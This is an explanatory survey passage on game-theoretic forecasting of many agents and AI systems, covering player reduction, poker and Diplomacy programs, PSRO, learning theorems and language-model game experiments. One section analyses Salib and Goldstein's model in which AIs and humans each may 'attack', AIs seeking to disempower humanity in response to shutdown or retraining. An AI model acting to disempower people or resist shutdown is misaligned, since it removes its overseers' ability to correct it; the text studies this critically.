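When there are very many agents, a forecaster can track the share who take each action instead of tracking each agent. In a *mean-field* model, each agent responds to these shares but is too small to change them. The forecaster looks for shares that arise when every agent responds to them as well as it can.

Suppose 1,000 delivery robots choose between two roads. The slow road takes 20 minutes. The fast road takes 10 minutes plus 30 minutes multiplied by the share of robots that use it. If the fast road were quicker, more robots would take it, so in equilibrium both roads take 20 minutes and a third of the robots use the fast one.

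The same formula gives a different answer for two robots. One robot alone on the fast road is half the traffic, so its trip would take 25 minutes, longer than on the other road, and neither robot uses the fast road. If one company controls all 1,000 robots and wants to minimise their average time, it sends only a sixth of them down the fast road, because it takes into account the delay each robot causes the others. A forecaster dealing with many copies of one AI model therefore has to decide whether to model them as separate players or as a single player.

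*Player reduction* replaces a large group of players with a small one. The simplest version models the 1,000 robots as two players who each control 500. This is the same as the two-robot game, and it wrongly forecasts an empty fast road because each player's decision moves half the traffic. A better version, the *twins reduction*, also has two players, but each treats itself as a single robot and the other player as the remaining 999. A robot alone on the fast road then takes just over 10 minutes, and one that joins all the others there takes 40. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each takes the fast road about a third of the time, as in the full game.

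The agreement is exact here because travel time rises linearly with traffic. If the fast road jammed suddenly once half the robots were on it, a two-player model that included only the empty road and the full road would miss the jam. Wellman and colleagues say that player reduction can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but that a generalisation of the twins method has been reasonably accurate in a range of natural games. Brinkman (2018) used four or six players to represent financial markets with up to 216 agents, and found that the extra amount an agent could gain by deviating was small compared with the markets' random variation.

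### What poker programs leave out

Poker researchers have had to shrink games with few players but a vast number of situations. Some of this shrinking loses no strategic information. For example, a player's first two cards can form 1,326 combinations, but before any shared cards appear, suits matter only in whether they match, so 169 cases are enough.

Most of the shrinking loses information. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in the version researchers use, has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at this game over 120,000 hands in 2017. For its precomputed strategy, it sorted the 55 million possible card situations in the third betting round into 2.5 million groups, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth round into 1.25 million. It played every hand in a group the same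 way. Its model also included only some bet sizes. When an opponent bet an amount outside the model, Libratus solved a new model of the rest of the hand with that bet included.

Pluribus, from the same researchers, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Players could bet any whole number of dollars from 100 to 10,000, but Pluribus considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. It also used *limited look-ahead*, stopping its search before the end of the hand and estimating what would follow.

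Chess programs can stop searching before the end of a game by giving each position they reach a value. With hidden information, a single value can be misleading. If both players follow the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, rock, paper and scissors all have a value of 0. A program that chose its moves using only these values might play rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would always win. In the poker program Pluribus, the search instead let each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand from the point where it stopped: the precomputed strategy, or a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising.

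Kevin Waugh and colleagues showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (2009) that a more detailed model of a game sometimes gives a weaker strategy. They used a poker game with six cards, small enough to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each strategy. In some cases, adding detail to the cards or the bets in the model produced an equilibrium strategy that lost more to such an opponent in the full game.

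A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Let a win with scissors pay 3 and any other win pay 1.

- If the model contains only rock, the program plays rock and loses at most 1 per round in the real game, to paper.
- If the model contains rock and paper, the program plays paper and loses up to 3 per round, to scissors.
- If the model contains all three actions, the program can avoid losing on average.

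The second model is more accurate than the first, but the program uses the extra detail to defend itself against the wrong opponent. Waugh and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the model simplifies only the program's own options and keeps all of the opponent's. In the example, a program limited to rock and paper that prepares for all three replies plays rock three-fifths of the time and loses at most 0.6 per round. But keeping all the opponent's options often makes the model too large again.

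Larger models of the game have usually made poker programs stronger in practice. But a strong program only needs a strategy that is hard to beat, whereas a forecaster needs to know what the other players will do. A program whose model treats two different hands as the same could win money from professionals and still predict their bets badly, if the professionals play those hands differently.

Diplomacy is closer to the forecaster's task, because seven players negotiate in ordinary language and nobody can do well without predicting the others. Each turn, they give orders to all their armies and fleets at once, and the number of legal combinations is between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>64</sup>. Meta's Cicero (2022) used a model trained on people's games to propose likely orders for each player, usually no more than a few dozen, and considered only those when planning. It then wrote messages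 that fit the moves it intended to make and those it wanted the recipient to make. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once.

Cicero could ignore nearly every legal move because people also ignore them. A forecaster can do the same for any agents whose past behaviour is on record, using that record to draw up a short list of likely moves, but the list may leave out the moves that make a new kind of agent dangerous.

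### Filling in the table by simulation

Analysts often can't write down the payoffs of a situation but can build a simulator of it, such as a program that runs an auction. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* uses the simulator to produce a small game. The analyst picks a few strategies, simulates every combination many times, enters the average payoffs in a table, and solves the resulting game. With AI agents, each strategy could be an actual model with a particular set of instructions.

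Wellman and colleagues give an example in which three bidders compete in three auctions, one after another. Each bidder works out how much the next item would add to what it has already won, then bids 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. By symmetry there are only ten combinations to simulate, and the survey's authors ran each one 10,000 times. A bidder's average payoffs were:

| The other two bid | It bids 30% | It bids 50% | It bids 70% |
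|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 30% and 50% | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 50% and 50% | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 30% and 70% | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 50% and 70% | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 70% and 70% | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 70% is never best, so we can eliminate it. Without it, 30% is always better than 50%, so we forecast that everyone bids 30%. This is clearly an equilibrium, since a bidder who switched to 50% would lose more than 7. But it may not be the only one. If everyone bids 50%, a bidder gains just 0.1 by switching to 30%, which could be due to chance in the simulations. If switching actually lowers the bidder's payoff, everyone bidding 50% is also an equilibrium.

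With fewer simulations, chance makes many combinations of strategies look like equilibria when they aren't. Wellman and colleagues tested this on 100 random auction games and found many false equilibria after 100 runs of each combination, with the number falling steadily up to 1,000 runs. Analysts can allow for this noise by accepting any combination in which no player appears to gain more than a set amount by switching strategies. If every estimated payoff is within 1 point of the truth, a limit of 2 points keeps every true equilibrium, and no player can really gain more than 4 points by switching from a combination that passes. Running more simulations is not always practical, since a single run can be slow (one supply-chain game took seven hours of processor time per run), and it doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself.

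The table also omits strategies that nobody simulated. When Wellman and colleagues tried a bid of 40% against two bidders at 30%, it earned 50.5, slightly less than the 51.5 from bidding 30%, so the forecast held. Another untested strategy, such as a bid of 20% or a rule that depends on who won the earlier auctions, might change the forecast.

*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, searches for such strategies automatically. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The computer

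1. starts with one or a few strategies;
2. simulates them against each other and fills in the payoff table;
3. solves the table, usually for an equilibrium;
4. trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that solution;
5. adds the new strategy to the table and repeats from step 2.

It stops when the new strategy gains almost nothing, or when time runs out.

The order in which strategies enter the table can matter a lot. Wellman and colleagues describe a two-player game with four strategies. If an analyst adds them in numerical order and solves the game each time, the amount a player could gain by using a strategy outside the table rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then falls to 0 when the last one enters. The forecast gets worse before it gets better, as with Waugh's poker models. PSRO would add the fourth strategy right after the first, because the fourth is the best response to the first,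 and would then be finished. PSRO isn't always so efficient. In one auction game, adding some strategies at random sped up the search, and training only against the current equilibrium can produce strategies that are weak against everything else.

When PSRO stops, its training method has found no better strategy, but one may still exist. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, measured this gap in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. They ran PSRO for 20 repetitions, then tested its solution against 43 hand-written programs, many from past competitions. Random play would break even on average against every program, but the standard version of PSRO, which trains neural networks, lost by an average of 109 rounds, and by 423 to the program it did worst against.

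Hennes and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each new strategy as a computer program. One version of this method beat the 43 opponents by an average of 160 rounds and lost to its toughest opponent by 38. Another won by an average of 51 and lost to its toughest opponent by 25. The language model had presumably read about many ways to play the game, so it could propose strategies that trial and error had not found. People can also read the programs, which helps a forecaster see what kind of strategy is missing. But the test covers only 43 opponents, and some other program might beat these solutions by more.

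### Turning language into moves

Agents that talk have far more possible actions than poker players have. Someone who writes 50 words from a vocabulary of 20,000 can produce about 10<sup>215</sup> different messages, though almost all are nonsense.

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, make a dialogue small enough to solve by treating the instruction behind each message as the action. In their debate game, a player tells a language model to argue from logic, character or emotion, and the model writes the message. After a fixed number of messages, another language model scores the debate. With three instructions per turn, they can build the game tree and solve it with *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a method from poker research in which players repeatedly shift towards actions that would have given them better results.

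Each replacement introduces errors. A separate model read 100 debate messages and correctly guessed the instruction behind 75 of them, compared with about 33 for random guessing. If each message has an independent 75% chance of carrying the intended style, all four messages in a debate will do so only 32% of the time. The scoring model also makes errors. In two other games, about trading fruit and scheduling meetings, Gemp and colleagues could calculate the correct payoffs, and the larger scoring model's average error was often below 10%. A debate has no correct payoff to compare with, so the solution predicts what the scoring model would rate highly.

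On a scale from 0 to 1, a debater's score rose by 0.106 on average when it switched from no particular instruction to the solver's choice. If both debaters already followed the solver, switching to another listed instruction gained only 0.024, though this test didn't cover every possible message. Gemp and colleagues also used PSRO to invent new instructions, but say that it can never fully explore the possibilities of language.

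Language models can also read a description of a situation and write it down as a game. *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests in which GPT-4o translated stories about families, businesses and wars into code for two-player games with simultaneous moves. The code was valid in 98% of cases and matched the story in 88%. Valid code that describes the wrong game is the most worrying result for a forecaster, because a computer will solve it without any warning.

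*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) extends the idea to games with several moves and hidden information. Its system first works out which situations a player can't tell apart, then builds the whole game and corrects its own code. It produced accurate games significantly more often than simpler methods. A small misreading in the first step can reverse a forecast. For example, if a translation of matching pennies lets the second player see the first player's coin, the second player wins every time instead of half the time.

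These tests used stories that contained a definite game. In a real dispute, people may disagree about who the players are and what they can do, and then there is no correct translation to measure an error rate against.

In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, Zhu (2025) treats prompts as strategies. A prompt leads a language model to take each action with some probability. If each player has a finite list of prompts and can choose among them at random, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Against a fixed opponent, a player limited to prompts can never do better than one who chooses actions freely, because the available prompts may not produce every possible set of action probabilities.

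A limit on a player's options can help that player if the opponent adjusts to it. In the uneven pennies game, A's prize for matching on heads is 4 and every other prize is 1. Suppose A can choose freely, but B has only two prompts, which make its model play heads 40% or 90% of the time. B can't play heads 20% of the time, as it would in the usual equilibrium, so A always plays heads and B uses the 40% prompt. A's average payoff rises from 0.8 to 1.6, and B's rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because A is now predictable. A forecaster who knew the payoffs but had not measured what the prompts do would mispredict both players.

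### Humanity and AI as two players

An analyst can also simplify a situation by hand, keeping only a few players and choices. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what would happen if companies built AI systems roughly as capable as people, with goals that people don't share. Their model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes switching the AIs off or retraining them.

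| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein conclude that large-scale conflict is the default under current law, which treats AI systems as property.

They give three reasons for using two players. Classic models of war treat each country as a single player. The law would tend to unite people behind a company that wanted to switch off its AI. And copies of an AI with identical goals might act as one player.

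The payoffs rest on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, attacks destroy some value, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war between two attackers destroys more than a one-sided attack. The conclusion also requires that a one-sided attacker get more than the 3,000 it would have had in peace, which these assumptions don't guarantee. If the fighting destroyed so much that the attacker got only 2,900, all four assumptions could still hold, but the game would be a stag hunt, in which peace is also an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That is a good reason to test a remedy on it, but it doesn't show that conflict is likely.

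Their own tests show how much the result depends on the payoffs. Suppose the law protects AIs from deletion, and humans can exploit them instead of attacking. With the payoffs above, humans could take 3,500 and leave the AIs 1,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit them than settle for 3,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split satisfies both sides, because leaving the AIs 1,000 would give humans only 2,999.

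Salib and Goldstein's preferred remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly, with each exchange worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side would have earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a one-sided attack, so peaceful trade becomes an equilibrium.

Mutual attack is also still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. The risk-dominance test assumes that the other side is equally likely to attack or trade. Under that assumption, attacking is worth 3,000 on average, and trading is worth more only if the whole series of exchanges is worth over 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 exchanges.

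Impatience is a bigger problem. If each exchange counts for less than 99.94% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000, so no number of exchanges is enough. The same is true if there is more than a 0.06% chance after each exchange that trade will end for another reason, such as AIs no longer needing anything humans can offer. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general just mean that more exchanges are necessary, but this only holds when the discounting is weaker than that.

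Adding a single option can change the forecast without any new laws. Suppose each side can also guard itself, which costs 500 and makes an attack on it mostly fail. The table shows what a side gets from each action:

| | Other side attacks | Other side ignores | Other side guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1,000 | 5,000 | 800 |
| **Ignore** | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| **Guard** | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

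Each side does best to guard if the other attacks, ignore the danger if the other guards, and attack if the other ignores the danger. In the only equilibrium, each side attacks with probability 1/4, ignores with probability 1/3 and guards with probability 5/12. Each side's expected payoff is 2,250 instead of 1,000. The chance that at least one side attacks is 44%, while war was certain in the original model.

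Adding players can shift the forecast toward peace or toward war. Suppose a second AI, with goals of its own, can see a one-sided attack begin and then join either side. If it helps the defender, so that the attacker gets 2,000 and the defender gets 500, attacking is no longer dominant and peace becomes an equilibrium alongside war. If it helps the attacker in return for 1,000, the attacker still gets 4,000 and attacking remains dominant.

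Dividing humanity into several players can make conflict more likely. As Salib and Goldstein note, a company that replaces its AI keeps the benefits, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on other people. Suppose the replacement is worth 40 to the company but has a 5% chance of starting a conflict in which humanity would lose 2,000, with the company bearing a tenth of that loss. Humanity acting as a single player would expect a net loss of 60 and leave the AI alone, but the company expects a net gain of 30 and replaces it.

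## Can strategic agents learn to predict one another?

A forecaster who has solved a game still needs a reason to think the players will reach the solution. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for equilibrium require each player to know what the other believes, and players who have just met have no obvious way to know that. They might learn it by playing the same game many times.

### A grain of truth

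In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) prove that players can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to what the others are in fact doing. This main condition is called a *grain of truth*. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a probability for each strategy the others might be using. After every round it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the strategies that best fit what happened, and it always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

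Suppose Row thinks there is a 99% chance that Column decides whether to cooperate or defect by tossing a fair coin each round, and a 1% chance that Column alternates between the two. A coin would produce a given sequence of ten moves only one time in 1,024, so if Column alternates for ten rounds, Row's probability that Column is following the alternating strategy rises from 1% to 91%. After twenty rounds it is above 99.9%. If Row had initially given that strategy zero probability, no number of rounds would have raised it.

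Under Kalai and Lehrer's condition, each player eventually forecasts about as well as if it knew the other's strategy. If the other randomises, the player learns the probabilities but still can't predict the next draw. Since the players also choose best responses, their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* points out that this need not mean repeating an equilibrium of the one-round game. By the folk theorem, patient players could end up in any of a huge number of patterns, so the result gives a forecaster reason to expect an equilibrium but doesn't identify which one.

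### Why the condition is hard to meet

A player's beliefs have to allow for what the other player does, and the other player is learning too. Suppose each player in the uneven pennies game believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. A estimates B's probability from past rounds, then plays heads if the estimate is above one fifth and tails if it is below. A's choice therefore depends on what B has done, but B's beliefs give no weight to A playing this way. A's beliefs about B are wrong for the same reason.

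Widening the beliefs doesn't solve the problem. If each player believes that the other remembers at most the last five rounds, the best response requires remembering more than five. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves a general version of this, extending his own result from 1997. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs go with a set of strategies that meets three requirements:

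- Players who use any strategies from the set learn to predict each other.
- The set contains a best response to each player's beliefs.
- The set is diverse, so that if it contains a strategy, it also contains certain simple variations on it.

The proof relies on an "evil twin", Nachbar's term for an opponent against which a given strategy does badly. A diverse set contains one for any strategy a player might choose. The first requirement means that the player would learn to predict this opponent and would then want to abandon the strategy, so the strategy was not a best response in every situation that might arise.

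Starting with beliefs about every possible strategy doesn't guarantee that a player will learn to predict its opponent. Whatever rule the player uses to make predictions, there is a possible opponent who always takes the action to which the rule gives a lower probability, so the player never learns to predict that opponent.

None of this proves that real learners fail. *Belief Learning* notes that variants of a simple method called *fictitious play*, in which each player expects the other to act with the frequencies seen so far, converge in many games even though the players' beliefs about how the other chooses are wrong. Nachbar's theorem does rule out arguing from rationality alone that learning will produce equilibrium, so a forecaster who expects equilibrium has to say what the agents believed at the start and why those beliefs were compatible.

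### When both players are rational and neither can predict

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that in some games learning must fail, whatever form the players' initial beliefs take. Their example is a version of matching pennies with snacks as prizes. If both choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A chooses heads and B chooses tails, A buys B a Coke. If A chooses tails and B chooses heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows its own tastes but not the other's. Suppose for now that each cares only about the current round.

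Over the first ten rounds, B alternates between tails and heads, ending on heads. A predicts tails next and plays tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, it expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. The same happens with any pair of confident predictions, because each leads to a definite action and one player always loses. The loser would have acted differently if it had predicted well. So for both players to predict well, at least one has to randomise, and the other has to know it.

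A rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose B thinks A will play heads with probability 12.7%. If we ignore what B spends on A's prizes, B is indifferent only if a Coke is worth 0.873/0.127, or about 6.9, times as much to it as a bag of chips. After ten rounds there are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible records of play. B makes one prediction from each record, and its own tastes don't affect that prediction because they reveal nothing about A. So at most 1,048,576 ratios could make B indifferent. B's true ratio could be any number in a continuous range, so the probability that it is one of these is zero. The same argument works after any number of rounds and for either player, so neither ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

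The theorem also covers players who look ahead. Its assumptions are:

- Two players repeat a finite zero-sum game for ever and see all past actions. In every equilibrium of the one-round game, each player uses all its actions with positive probability.
- Before the first round, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous range. Both players know how chance makes the draws, but each learns only its own payoffs.
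- Both players maximise their expected payoffs exactly, with any discount factors below 1, and learn about each other only from observed actions.

If the range is small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict the other if the average squared gap between the player's forecasts and the other's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. This standard is fairly lenient, because it permits bad forecasts as long as they become rare. A corollary extends the result to any finite game whose payoffs include normally distributed random amounts. These amounts are occasionally large enough to turn any game into one like matching pennies, so there is always some chance that learning fails. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent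 Learning* (Young, 2007) describes the result as an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions.

The assumption of exact maximisation matters a great deal. A player that makes logit errors randomises whenever its two actions are close in value, even if it isn't exactly indifferent, so another player could learn its probabilities. Slightly irrational agents may therefore find each other easier to predict than perfectly rational agents do. The continuous range of payoffs matters too. According to *Belief Learning*, if the players' actual payoffs had a positive probability from the start, players who learn to predict the course of play approach an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing.

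### What an outside observer can still see

Foster and Young stress that their theorem is about the players' predictions. An observer may still accurately predict how often each player chooses heads. If both players in the uneven pennies game use fictitious play, for example, A's long-run frequency of heads approaches one half and B's approaches one fifth, as in the Nash equilibrium. But in nearly every round, each player takes a definite action while expecting the other to randomise.

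*Belief Learning* warns that play may go through obvious cycles even while the average frequencies converge. A forecaster who predicted a 20% chance of heads in each round would then be right about the total but wrong about nearly every round. The total is enough for deciding how many Cokes to stock, but not for betting against B in the next round.

### Learning only what will happen

Under Nachbar's first requirement, players must be able to predict any opponent in the set, including opponents that no rational player would imitate. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that to reach equilibrium, players only have to predict the play that results when both choose good responses to their beliefs.

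Norman uses a game in which Row and Column get 2 each if Row plays heads and Column plays tails, 1 each if they do the reverse, and nothing if they match. The evil twin of a Row that always plays heads is a Column that also always plays heads. This Column gets nothing forever, although it could get 2 by switching to tails, so Row can safely leave it out of its beliefs. In matching pennies, however, the opponent that ruins a player's strategy profits by doing so. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius".

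Norman identifies the games with this problem by comparing two numbers for each player. The first is the best payoff the player could get if it announced its action and the other player then chose its own best response. The second is the lowest average payoff the other player could hold it to by randomising. A game belongs to this class, which Norman calls MM*, if the first number is lower than the second for every player.

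| | Best payoff after announcing | Lowest payoff the other can hold it to |
|---|---|---|
| Row in Norman's game | 2 | 2/3 |
| A in the uneven pennies game | 0 | 4/5 |
| B in the uneven pennies game | 0 | 1/2 |

Outside this class, learning and best responses can be compatible. For example, Norman shows that players can learn to coordinate on matching actions if both know a limit on how many rounds the other remembers and start with equal weight on all strategies within that limit. His argument fails if they know only that the other's memory is finite. He also proves that the conflict remains inside the class when the players are impatient enough.

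### Predicting agents as powerful as oneself

Another approach is to give agents beliefs broad enough to include agents like themselves, since AIXI's beliefs exclude such agents. Self-reference makes this difficult. If a program could predict every program, including those that consult it, someone could write a program that looks up its own predicted output and returns the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

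*Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this problem with a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that use the device. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The device answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer counts as wrong. Randomising removes the contradiction, as it does in matching pennies. The paper proves that a device exists that can handle all such questions at once.

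Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agents consider every environment that a program with access to the device could produce. Such a program can also compute the agents' own best strategies, so the environments they consider include ones containing other agents of the same kind. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), each agent therefore has a grain of truth even when the others are equally powerful.

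*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) extends this approach to agents that know only that their game belongs to some countable class. "Limit-computable" means that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, with no way to confirm that it has. These results therefore prove that grains of truth are possible, but they don't provide a design for an agent.

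They are compatible with Foster and Young's theorem because a countable class of games can include only countably many payoffs. Foster and Young draw payoffs at random from a continuous range, where any countable set has probability zero.

### Accurate forecasts and missed opportunities

Even players who predict each other perfectly may be wrong about what would happen if they behaved differently. Suppose Row and Column repeat the prisoner's dilemma for ever with a discount factor of 0.9. Each defects, but would start cooperating if the other cooperated once, and would continue as long as the other did. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other would respond this way and a 95% chance that it would always defect. Row would lose 1 point by cooperating once as a test. If the test worked, Row would get 3 points instead of 1 in every later round, a gain of 18 points after discounting. Since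 5% of 18 is 0.9, which is less than the 1 point lost, Row doesn't try it. Column reasons the same way, so both defect for ever, as each predicted.

This is a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and its beliefs are right about everything it observes. Kalai and Lehrer's condition doesn't prevent it, since each player assigns 5% probability to the other's true strategy. An outside forecaster with a long record of the game could make the same mistake as the players. The record supports a forecast of permanent defection, but if someone paid Row to cooperate once, both players would start cooperating.

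*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* applies the idea to an industry in which every company lets an AI agent choose its business model. The agents can choose from billions of options, but each sees results only for those it tries. In the model, they end up close to a self-confirming equilibrium. They forecast the results of their current choices almost perfectly, but may leave better business models untried. A manager could restart the search by adding a new option, but has little reason to if profits are already high. The proof depends on another grain-of-truth assumption, which is that each agent's set of theories includes one that matches the process behind its results.

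### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Language models don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so theorems about best responses may not apply to them. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, instead studies agents that draw one hypothesis about the other player at random, according to their beliefs, then play a best response as if it were certain. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the expected loss from doing this is at most the probability that two separate draws would differ. For example, the loss is at most 0.18 if an agent assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two hypotheses, and at most 0.02 if it assigns 99% and 1%.

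Kang proves that play eventually gets as close as one likes to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game, and stays there. The result requires that

- each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the one the other is actually using;
- the evidence eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response;
- each agent carries out the plan it selects;
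- the game is outside Norman's problem class.

The last requirement excludes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, so the theorem doesn't contradict Foster and Young's result. The first requirement is the hardest to meet. If both agents sample and learn, each agent's list must include the other's entire procedure for sampling and learning, which is Nachbar's difficulty again. A list of simple rules such as tit for tat generally won't include that procedure.

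Kang also covers agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards, if they know how the noise behaves and have the true payoffs on another finite list of possibilities. A separate theorem shows that, under similar conditions, agents that predict only the next move and respond to it settle on an equilibrium of the one-round game. Kang doesn't expect these agents to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

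Kang tested these ideas with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, a sales-promotion game between two firms, a game in which a helper wants a recipient to work, and a game in which a seller chooses a product's quality before the buyer can judge it. Two copies of the model played each other for at least 200 rounds, and Kang ran each version of each game 20 times. The table shows the range across the five games for rounds 190 to 200.

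| Play that counted as a success | Model chooses directly | Model predicts the next move, then acts | Model samples a strategy, then plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| A cooperative pattern named in the prompt, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| A cooperative pattern named in the prompt, payoffs learned | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

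In the first row, the model that chose directly failed only in the product-quality game. That row is an easy test, because both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as successes in the prisoner's dilemma. The methods differ much more clearly in the second row, but there the prompt described the cooperative pattern and included an instruction for each agent to expect the other to follow it. Kang therefore treats it as a test of whether agents can carry out a pattern given favourable beliefs. The result doesn't show that they would have discovered the pattern or learned to trust a stranger.

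In the sampling method, the language model only picks the other player's strategy from a short list, and the surrounding software simulates the possible replies and chooses the best. The results are therefore better evidence for using such software than for forecasting that a language model will cooperate without it. Both players were also copies with the same list, so the results don't show what would happen between agents from different developers.

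### If only one side can predict

Access to an agent's strategy could replace all this learning. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, argues that if a human has such access and an AI can't predict the human, the AI can't be superhuman in every game. He makes three assumptions:

- *Access*: the human can read the AI's code and take its strategy as given.
- *Rationality*: the human plays a best response to that strategy.
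- *Freedom of the Mind*: the AI can't copy the human's brain or use such a copy to predict what the human will do.

Ismail defines a superhuman AI as one that earns more than the human in at least one game and no less in any other, when they play each game in both roles. Its strategy must also never be below average by human experts' standards.

His proof uses a long version of the centipede game. People usually pass at first and earn more as a result, so an AI that nearly always took the money at once would earn less than average. The AI therefore has to pass with a reasonable probability. The human, who knows when the AI plans to take, takes one move earlier. With McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move payoffs, an AI that moves first and plans to take at move 3 gets $0.20 and the human gets $0.80, because the human takes at move 2.

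Only the requirement about average play rules out an AI that always takes at its first chance. Such an AI would earn $0.50 over the two roles. A human who responded as well as possible would earn the same, so the AI would never fall behind. Experts judge whether the AI's play looks average, and their judgement depends on whom they have watched. If they had watched the chess players in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's experiment, this strategy might look quite normal to them.

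Ismail's argument has a further problem if the AI can randomise. Suppose the AI passes at move 1 if it moves first, and takes with probability 80% at every other chance. The human can read this rule but can't see the random draws in advance. Passing is still the human's best response at every move except the last, where the human takes if it is their turn, because the sum grows fast enough to justify the risk. The average earnings are then:

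| | Human earns | AI earns |
|---|---|---|
| AI moves first | $0.96 | $1.44 |
| Human moves first | $0.54 | $1.22 |

The human does everything that Ismail assumes and still earns less than the AI in both roles. Ismail's own game is longer and has different payoffs, but his proof relies on the same inference, that a player who plays a best response earns more than the other player. In general, that inference is valid only if the human can also see the AI's random draws or the AI doesn't randomise.

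Freedom of the Mind protects the human less than it seems to, because the other two assumptions make the human predictable. Anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate how a rational person will respond to a known strategy, without copying that person's brain. The AI in the table benefits from this predictability, much as the prosecutor benefited from committing to an investigation the judge could see.

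In a zero-sum game, the human would gain nothing on average from reading the AI's equilibrium strategy, so Ismail needs a game in which both players can gain. He acknowledges that a human without access to the AI's strategy might misjudge it, and that the AI could then be superhuman after all.

Ismail concludes that governments should strictly regulate the digital copying of human brains and that AI research should be widely accessible. But publishing research wouldn't satisfy his access assumption, which requires the human to have the strategy of the particular system they are facing and enough computing power to find the best response to it.

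## How well does game theory predict today's AI models?

In April 2026, Affonso reported 826,990 decisions by 25 language models in 38 games. In games of coordination and competition, the models played similarly to one another and close to what game theory recommends. For example, the highest bidder in a *Vickrey auction* wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders can never do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. The models generally bid that amount. They differed much more in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once.

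Every model saw the same payoffs, so a forecast based on those payoffs would have been the same for all of them. The company that built a model was a better predictor of its behavior than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. But a company's older models were a poor guide to its newer ones, because cooperation had fallen sharply among OpenAI's small models and risen sharply among Google's.

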